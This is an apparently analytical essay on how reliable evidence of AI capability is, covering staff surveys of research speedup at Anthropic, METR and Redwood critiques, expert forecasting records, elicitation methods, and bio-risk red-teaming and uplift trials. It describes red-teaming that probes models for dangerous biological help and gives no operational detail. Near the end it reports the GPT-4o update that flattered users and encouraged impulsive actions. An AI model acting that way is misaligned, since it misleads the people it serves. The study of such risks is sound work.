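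The last example shows that close observation can reveal something a score does not. On a test that counted only the fastest time, those reruns would have raised the model's score, but a colleague reading its notes could see that the model had improved nothing.

However, Anthropic chose the examples because they were easy to share and, in its view, typical. They show that the failures happened, but not how often they happened or whether an entry-level researcher would make fewer mistakes. A model with odd weaknesses could also speed up research without replacing anyone. Anthropic considered this unlikely because it thought a dramatic acceleration would require either very broad abilities or extreme specialised ones that staff would notice.

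Some staff initially credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions, but these turned out to be smaller when Anthropic looked into them. METR found something similar when it examined people's claims of tenfold productivity gains. Checking specific claims is slower than running a survey, but staff can be clearly right or wrong about a specific claim.

### Did Mythos Preview make staff four times as productive?

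In a separate poll, Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average. This is compatible with the other survey, in which most respondents thought the model couldn't replace even an entry-level colleague. If AI does three-quarters of a job almost instantly and can't do the rest, the person finishes in a quarter of the time, but the company still needs that person.

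Anthropic took the figure seriously but denied that it meant AI progress had become four times as fast. Research also depends on other things, such as computing power, and extra effort tends to bring diminishing returns. The company therefore estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a roughly 40-fold increase in productivity, about ten times the uplift it had observed.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, questions both numbers. Its first objection is that "four times as productive" could mean several things. The most demanding meaning, which Redwood calls serial labour acceleration, is that AI helps the company as much as if every employee did everything four times as fast without it, including thinking and attending meetings. A much weaker meaning is that last week's tasks would have taken four times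 as long without AI. Some of those tasks may have been barely worth doing, like the researcher's interactive charts in the earlier example.

Redwood thought it very unlikely that Mythos Preview had provided a fourfold serial acceleration. It guessed, with low confidence, that the true figure was about 1.55, and it believed that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought about it would give a figure closer to 1.5 than 4. A true figure of 4 would have cut Redwood's median forecast for full automation of coding from four years to about 1.3 years. Yet Anthropic hadn't published the wording of the question or said how long people spent answering it.

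Redwood's second objection is that if staff really did work 40 times as fast, progress would far more than double. It assumes that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from training models with more computing power. Faster researchers affect only the first part, and even there they also need computing power for experiments. If the amount of computing power for experiments stays the same, this gives:

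pace of progress = ⅔ × Lᵃ + ⅓

Here L is the serial labour acceleration and a is how much labour matters compared with computing power for experiments. The best guess for a is 0.55, though Redwood considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies the formula to all three values.

| Importance of labour (a) | Pace of progress if L is 4 | L needed to double the pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 |
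| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 |

None of these values is close to 40. Part of the gap may be due to diminishing returns, which Anthropic mentions but Redwood leaves out. The rest suggests that either Anthropic's poll didn't measure serial acceleration or the company discounted its staff's reports too heavily. If the true acceleration was 1.55 times, the same formula gives a pace of only about 1.2 times. In that case, Anthropic was right that its model fell well short of the threshold, even if its reasoning was doubtful.

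Other evidence hasn't settled the dispute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each of the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the code is as good as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, though others at METR disagree. Tokenfeed, a small news site, reports that a survey of 130 Anthropic employees also gave a figure of four times, and that the company believes the real number is somewhat lower.

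For future surveys, METR recommends asking more people and using more neutral wording. Redwood would rather hear from employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means, even if they don't represent the whole staff. Redwood's suggestion seems better, because an average isn't useful if each person has a different meaning in mind. But people who enjoy thinking about AI forecasts may also share opinions about how fast AI is progressing, so it would help to publish both groups' answers.

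### How the judgments held up

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but hadn't yet doubled the pace. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's clearest tests no longer registered gains in capability. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report in which Anthropic was less certain. The company's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

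A factor of 2 mattered because of the threshold in Anthropic's policy, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Under a revision made in July, a model would meet the threshold if the company both observed or expected progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and considered AI automation a plausible cause.

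METR published two reports on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version pointed to a speedup of 1.97 times. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

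The second report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated how fast the company's models were improving. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main public measure was an index that combines results from many benchmarks by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. They compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these results.

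| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Index of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times |

METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

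Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. For outsiders, METR's overall figure is therefore also partly expert testimony.

Anthropic's private estimate in the summer was close to METR's in the autumn, but neither was nearly precise enough to distinguish "just below 2" from "about 2". Taken at face value, METR's interval leaves roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above the threshold of 2. The main problem in August was that Anthropic's public statement sounded more certain than its private view. By early November, the company said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, thinks it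 had already met it.

Comparing Anthropic's summer estimate with METR's assessment is a weak test of the staff surveys. Anthropic's estimate drew on measured indicators as well as opinion, and METR's assessment included employee surveys and interviews, so the two aren't independent checks on what staff believe. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, whereas the surveys asked whether a model could take over a colleague's job. The models could have been improving twice as fast without being able to do that. An estimate for the whole year since October 2025 also doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about Mythos Preview in April.

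Cotra found a closer match with what staff say about uplift. She reasons that doubling overall progress would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to achieve that. She raises this to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff have informally put their uplift from the latest internal models at about 12 times, which she calls surprisingly close to her estimate.

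The match depends heavily on Cotra's assumptions. Redwood's formula, which leaves out the growing difficulty of finding improvements, needs a speedup of only 5.3 times to double the pace, less than half the staff's figure. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain. Her estimate makes a large uplift more believable than it seemed in April, but it doesn't show that staff can tell a speedup of 12 times from one of 6.

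Some well-informed outsiders underestimated how much AI R&D would accelerate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. Staff had the advantage of using models the public hadn't seen. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump, with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

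## How accurate are expert judgments of AI capability, and can structured elicitation improve them?

Expert elicitation means using a set procedure to ask specialists for their judgments, often as probabilities. It is most useful for questions that no benchmark can settle, such as how much a chatbot would help a beginner make a virus. But "expert" can mean someone who knows the task, someone who knows AI systems or someone who is good at forecasting, and few people are all three.

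Virologists know which steps of an experiment tend to go wrong, but they may not have tried the newest models and have no special knowledge of what the next ones will do. AI researchers know how developers train models and why a test score may mislead, but may know little about laboratory work. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, are practised at turning scattered evidence into probabilities but usually depend on specialists for that evidence. Grace, Stewart and colleagues warn in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that the AI researchers they surveyed may lack general forecasting skill.

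### Virology

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would reach various milestones. One milestone was for AI to outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix failed laboratory experiments. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey.

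The median expert also put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best team. Taken at face value, o3's result made such an epidemic five times as likely. But someone who thought the milestone was more than five years away was probably imagining a much more capable system. Learning that o3 could reach it might reasonably lead them to decide that the test was a weaker sign of danger than it had seemed. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, the test measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

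Of the study's 13 capability scenarios, the institute highlighted two that models had probably reached, including this one. A forecast that is too late can be proven wrong within months, but it may take years to find out that a forecast was too early. So although the experts were badly wrong on this important question, their error doesn't show how often such experts underestimate AI.

On a practical test, experts made the opposite mistake. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many beginners would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

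| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI. But the median forecast of 27% was still too high, well above the 95% interval of about 1% to 13% for the group with language models.

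Much of the virologists' error came from overestimating how well beginners would do without AI. They expected 30% to succeed with only the internet, more than four times the actual share, perhaps because the work is routine for them. The superforecasters came closest on the success rates both with and without AI. But their forecasts imply that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' imply an increase of a third, so it is unclear whether the superforecasters were better at judging what AI would add. The differences between the groups of forecasters were also not statistically significant.

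Raising every forecast because o3's result suggested that experts underrate AI would have made the forecasts for this trial less accurate.

### Mathematics

In late 2024 the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. The best model solved 2% of them. Wolf (2025) reports that Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, predicted that the problems would "resist AIs for several years". A contributor to the benchmark's hardest tier recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that people thought models wouldn't get past 5%.

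Models were scoring 10% to 25% within months. The best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). On the hardest tier, which Epoch AI added later, scores rose from about zero in April 2025 to 90% by the summer of 2026.

These scores aren't all from quite the same test, because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026 (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, though *Thinking Machines* (2025) describes a verbal agreement not to train on them. That access might have helped OpenAI's models, but it can't explain why Anthropic's also reached 90% on the hardest tier.

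Tao made his remark informally and gave no probability, and people who want to show that a benchmark is hard have a reason to repeat it. But other forecasts by mathematicians were also too cautious. In interviews with Epoch AI, Tao didn't expect AI to do mathematical research unassisted within three or four years, and Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, guessed AI would take about ten years to overtake people. By autumn 2026, AI had solved five of a new set of 49 open problems by itself, and people working with AI had solved five more.

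The mathematicians were right that the problems were hard for people. But predicting when a machine would solve them also required knowing how fast training methods would improve, and number theorists have no special knowledge of that. AI researchers were no better at predicting AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. These are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar reward, and Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026.

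### Who was too slow?

Todd, who writes about AI and its risks, scored 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts were somewhat closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a leader predicted something within six months, people should have expected it in six to 18 months.

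| Question | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
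| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a score of only 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026. The institute collected those forecasts between 20 November and 20 December 2025, and the best score had already reached 53% by the end of that month.

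Todd's choice of date probably makes forecasters look more pessimistic than they were. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, but one that seemed too high could still come true. For example, Todd thinks his prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of the year may be too high, but it wasn't a miss yet. The misses are also closer to one large mistake than to five separate ones, because AI progress sped up after 2024 and many people expected it to slow again. Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

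A different selection of forecasts leads to the opposite conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the loudest public predictions. By August, four of the five it had settled were wrong, all because the forecasters expected too much too soon. Loud predictions are often extreme, so this is weak evidence about experts in general.

In a fairer test, researchers would choose the questions in advance and score them all at the deadline. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of this kind, in which 421 people forecast results for the end of 2025.

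| Question | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

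These forecasters did much better on mathematics than the mathematicians. Some of them had an advantage because they answered after o3 had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. They were also an unusual group, since most found the survey through a newsletter or social media account about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later, which is evidence against the idea that the forecasters did well simply because they were optimistic in a year of fast progress.

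### The same question in different words

Forecasts also depend on how the question is framed. In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. As a group, the researchers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

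A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the 69-year gap between the two forecasts is hard to justify. The change from "tasks" to "occupations" may not be the cause, though. The question about occupations came after others about specific jobs, such as surgeon, and only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

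Grace and colleagues asked researchers about tasks in two ways. Some researchers gave the number of years until they thought there was a 50% chance that AI could do a task. Others gave the chance within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years, and Grace and colleagues calculated the 50% point from their answers. The first method gave 17 years and the second 34. Nobody knows which is more accurate, so the survey gives them equal weight, and the headline date of 2047 depends partly on that choice.

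About 15% of the researchers contacted took part, which is respectable for a survey of this kind. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's organiser defends its methods but sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. Changes between surveys that use the same wording are more informative than any single forecast date. The forecast date for tasks moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

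Careful wording doesn't help if the answers are then reported in different terms. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its panel of AI experts, what share of panellists would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched reality. The average answer was 23%. According to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report presented this as the probability of the scenario, and the institute later corrected it. Someone could be nearly certain that the scenario won't happen and still expect 23% of the panel to choose it as the closest match.

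### Delphi and IDEA

Structured methods are designed to stop the loudest or most senior person from deciding the group's answer. The best known is Delphi, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Each expert first answers privately. An organiser then sends everyone a summary of the anonymised answers, ideally with reasons, and the experts privately revise their own. After two or three rounds, the mean or median of the final answers becomes the group's estimate.

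In an early exercise, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. Over five rounds the answers moved much closer together, but nobody could check whether they had become more accurate. Similarly, forecasters' estimates of the risk of an outbreak in 2028 moved closer together after Parry and colleagues showed them the laboratory results and one another's predictions, but it is unknown whether those estimates also became more accurate.

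Delphi usually improves accuracy on questions whose answers researchers can check. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with averaging people's separate answers. Delphi was more accurate in 12, less accurate in two and tied in two. Many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, so the benefit for specialists is less certain.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds discussion among the experts. For each quantity, experts look into the evidence and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. They then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who asks for counterarguments and clears up differences in how people read the question. Finally, each expert makes a second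 private estimate, which doesn't have to match the others', and the organiser averages these estimates.

In 2018, Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA by having 76 people in eight groups predict 14 measurements from the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' averages were almost always better than individuals' estimates, and discussion improved both. IDEA seems well suited to judging AI, where experts often disagree about what a question means. The discussion step could have revealed that some of the 16 staff in Anthropic's survey had a different threshold in mind, and it would have included everyone, not only those who gave worrying answers.

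### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA normally count every expert equally. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to those who do well on test questions whose answers the organisers know. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly:

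calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2N · Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

N is the number of test questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in band i, pᵢ is the share expected to fall in that band, and χ² is the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose Carla and David answer 20 test questions each. For Carla, the numbers of true answers in the four bands are 1, 9, 9 and 1, exactly as they should be, so she scores 1. For David they are 5, 5, 5 and 5, so half of the true answers fell outside ranges he was 90% sure of, and he scores about 0.0001.

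Experts can be well calibrated just by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores informativeness by comparing each expert's answers with an even spread over all plausible values. If Carla's 90% ranges are centred and cover half of the plausible values, she scores 0.37. If David's cover a tenth, he scores 1.76. Each expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their informativeness score, and Carla still gets almost all the weight because her calibration score is so much higher. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the organisers choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score.

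In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that had used the model. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of them, but that comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, a weakness that critics such as Robert Clemen had already pointed out in earlier evidence. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, performance weighting still did better in 26 studies. Its ranges were much narrower, but it was less well calibrated than equal weighting on the new questions. The model's advantage therefore depends on how much someone values precision, and calibration may matter more for a decision about safety.

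Selecting judges by performance can also help when many of them are poor. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared AI forecasting programs with professional human forecasters, where a score of zero means the two are equally good. A team of the ten best programs scored −0.26, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Human experts on a panel probably differ less in quality than these programs do, so selecting among them would help less.

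### What to ask AI experts

Cooke's model works only if the test questions call for the same kind of judgment as the real question, so trivia about the history of AI wouldn't be suitable. If the real question is how much a model would help beginners in a laboratory, the experts could predict the results of unpublished trials like Active Site's. If the real question is what a model could do after three months of better scaffolding, organisers could show staff an older model's early results on private tasks and ask what it scored three months later. Staff who had worked on those tasks would have to skip those questions, because they might remember the answers.

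The set should mix benchmark scores with practical results. If it contained only benchmark scores, an expert who always expects rapid progress would have earned a high weight in 2025 and might then have badly overestimated how much AI would help in a laboratory.

AI forecasts also tend to succeed or fail together. Cooke's formula treats 20 test questions as 20 separate pieces of evidence, but if they are all about next year's benchmark scores, one wrong belief about the pace of progress could distort every answer. Questions from different years and kinds of work would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a good record with last year's models may not carry over to next year's, and no test question closely resembles a catastrophe that has never happened.

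### What sixteen colleagues are worth

Experts can share errors too. Suppose n judges are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. If each judge's error has variance σ², the error of their average has this variance:

σ² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m fully independent judges, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

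m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 16 colleagues with a correlation of 0.5, this is 16 / 8.5, or about 1.9.

| Correlation between errors | 4 judges | 16 judges | 1,000 judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 6.4 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, a group of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, for example, the limit is two. Nobody has published the correlation for an AI company's staff, but it could well be high, because colleagues use the same models, read the same internal messages and hear the same success stories. A company could estimate it by asking staff test questions and checking how often they err in the same direction.

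Discussion can make experts more accurate while also making their remaining errors more similar. Agreement after a discussion is therefore weaker evidence than agreement before it, which is a good reason to publish experts' private first estimates along with their final ones.

Averaging the judgments of four people from different backgrounds, whose errors have a correlation of 0.1, gives a more accurate estimate than averaging those of 1,000 colleagues whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, as long as each of the four is about as accurate as a colleague. Outsiders may be less accurate, especially if they haven't used the model, so a company that wants independent judgments has to give them access to it and time to use it.

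## What do red-teamers' reports establish?

Red-teamers, some of them outside specialists, probe a model for dangerous abilities or failures, often before its release. One might look for prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, while a virologist might work through a dangerous project on paper to see how much the model helps.

The people who decide what to do about a model may receive red-teamers' findings as transcripts, ratings or overall opinions. A transcript shows what the red-teamer typed and how the model replied. A rating reduces hours of these exchanges to a number, and an opinion such as "useful, but no substitute for an expert" leaves out even more. At Anthropic, specialists write up the findings and collect comments from colleagues, and then the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgment.

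### Finding something and finding nothing

If a red-teamer gets a model to break into a test computer and a colleague can repeat the result, the model has that ability, however strange the prompt was. The result doesn't show how many other people could get the model to do the same.

A red-teamer who finds nothing has shown much less than one who finds a dangerous ability. If such an ability appears in one of every 10,000 attempts, a team that makes 1,000 attempts will probably never see it, but users who make a million will see it about 100 times. Skilled red-teamers should do better, because they look where they expect trouble, but if they all expect it in the same places, they will all miss trouble elsewhere.

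What red-teamers find also depends on their skills. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that getting a model's best scientific work still takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and often several rounds of attempts, and that performance dropped quickly without good guidance. So a virologist who has barely used chatbots might miss a capability that a virologist working with an experienced chatbot user could find.

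Even a success is hard to confirm in biology. Anyone with the right setup can rerun a computer break-in, but Anthropic couldn't test whether the biological designs from its pre-launch evaluations would work. A "success" in biological red-teaming is usually an expert's judgment that a plan looks workable.

### Experts' ratings and a measured trial

Anthropic collected both expert ratings of Claude Mythos Preview and trial results on similar questions. More than a dozen specialists explored how much the model would help someone cause a biological or chemical catastrophe, and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 2 meant it saved an expert meaningful time, a 3 was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant insights that few experts could provide. They also rated how workable the resulting plan was, from 0 to 3.

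Anthropic treated a median rating of 2 as a meaningful sign that the model could help people with basic technical training to produce known weapons. For new kinds of weapon, it looked for a 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three. The experts' actual median rating was 2. Two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

Some of these ratings may be too high. Several experts found that the model helped most on subjects they knew least about, and one cautioned that people may not recognise errors outside their own field. The readers in Bower's experiment who gave writers credit for false details had the same problem.

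Experts can also disagree widely. When three chemistry experts rated a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0, according to Anthropic's September 2026 system card. They may have differed in their scenarios, skill with the model or standards, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone. Reporting only the median would have hidden the disagreement.

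In the trial, biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol in virology. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
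| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 failures notable. Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six who had only the internet. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is less certain. The Opus 4.6 group had a worse average than the group with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps by chance or because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. If chance or scheduling can produce a difference of one failure, the difference of 2.3 between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is suggestive but not conclusive.

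The experts' reports and the trial's results both indicated that the model was useful but couldn't replace a specialist. But most of the red-teamers reached a plan that they thought had only narrow gaps, while every protocol in the trial had at least two critical failures. In a separate trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophe on paper, and outside graders found technical gaps in even the best plans.

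One possible reason is that the red-teamers knew more than the biologists and made better plans. Another is that they were rating plans they had helped write. The same pattern appeared with Mythos 5. Red-teamers graded their own scenarios as largely feasible, but none of the five teams in a planning trial produced a plan that was free of critical gaps on close examination. Having outside graders rate the red-teamers' plans would help separate the two explanations.

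The evidence on progress was mixed as well. Critical failures fell from 6.6 to 4.3 in the protocol trial, and two red-teamers who had also tested Opus 4.6 raised their feasibility scores for the same scenario. But the graders of the catastrophe plans thought the results were similar to those of earlier models.

### Exercises without a comparison group

In an exercise run by Anthropic, six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. All six pairs had Mythos 5. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist beat all three pairs with a plant disease specialist, which Anthropic called its strongest single sign that the model might substitute for rare expertise. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five pairs and Mythos 5.1, the specialists came out slightly ahead. Both exercises had too few pairs for either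 ranking to mean much.

The exercise also couldn't measure how much the model added, because nobody worked without it. Graders estimated that the June plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. That may be right, but the developers in METR's study made the same kind of guess about their own work, and they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### Novices with and without AI

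Several trials have compared novices with and without AI. In 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, reports that the control group had only basic internet resources and that Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. The Future of Life Institute lists no such trial for the six other developers it compared.

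*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that gave 57 novices computer-based biology problems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the eight-week laboratory trial whose results virologists had overestimated.

| Trial | Task | Internet only | With AI |
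| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Written plan | 1 (baseline) | 2.53 times the baseline |
| Zhang and colleagues | Computer-based problems | about 5% correct | over 17% correct |
| Hong and colleagues | Core laboratory tasks | 6.6% finished | 5.2% finished |

The models were from the same generation, and Claude Opus 4 was available in all three trials, though only from halfway through Zhang and colleagues' study. Yet the results range from a large benefit to no detectable benefit. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. A red-teamer who sees only a written plan could therefore judge the plan correctly but overestimate how much the model would help someone carry it out.

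Hong and colleagues pooled all five of their laboratory tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

These multiples aren't comparable. Zhang and colleagues say that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and their accuracy was about three and a half times as high. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term because it doesn't specify the study's design, what the researchers measured or the direction of the effect.

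Participants' own opinions would have been a poor substitute for the scores. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people who were completely certain of an answer scored only about 45% with AI and 35% without it. In Hong's trial, people with AI thought less of its help in week eight than in week two, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Red-team exercises usually last hours or days, so they may end before early enthusiasm gives way to disappointment.

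Trials can also underestimate a model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them, though a more skilled user might.

A trial can also be too small, or make the wrong comparison. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a test in which 20 novices planned a task with either Reflection's model Beam or a rival, Kimi K3. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and there was one large outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. Twenty people are too few to support that conclusion, and even a much larger trial that found no difference between the models wouldn't support it by itself, because both might help a great deal.

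### When a model felt "slightly off"

Informal testers have sometimes noticed a problem that measurements did not show. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one case, the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Before a launch, experienced staff talk to the new model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them said this one felt slightly off.

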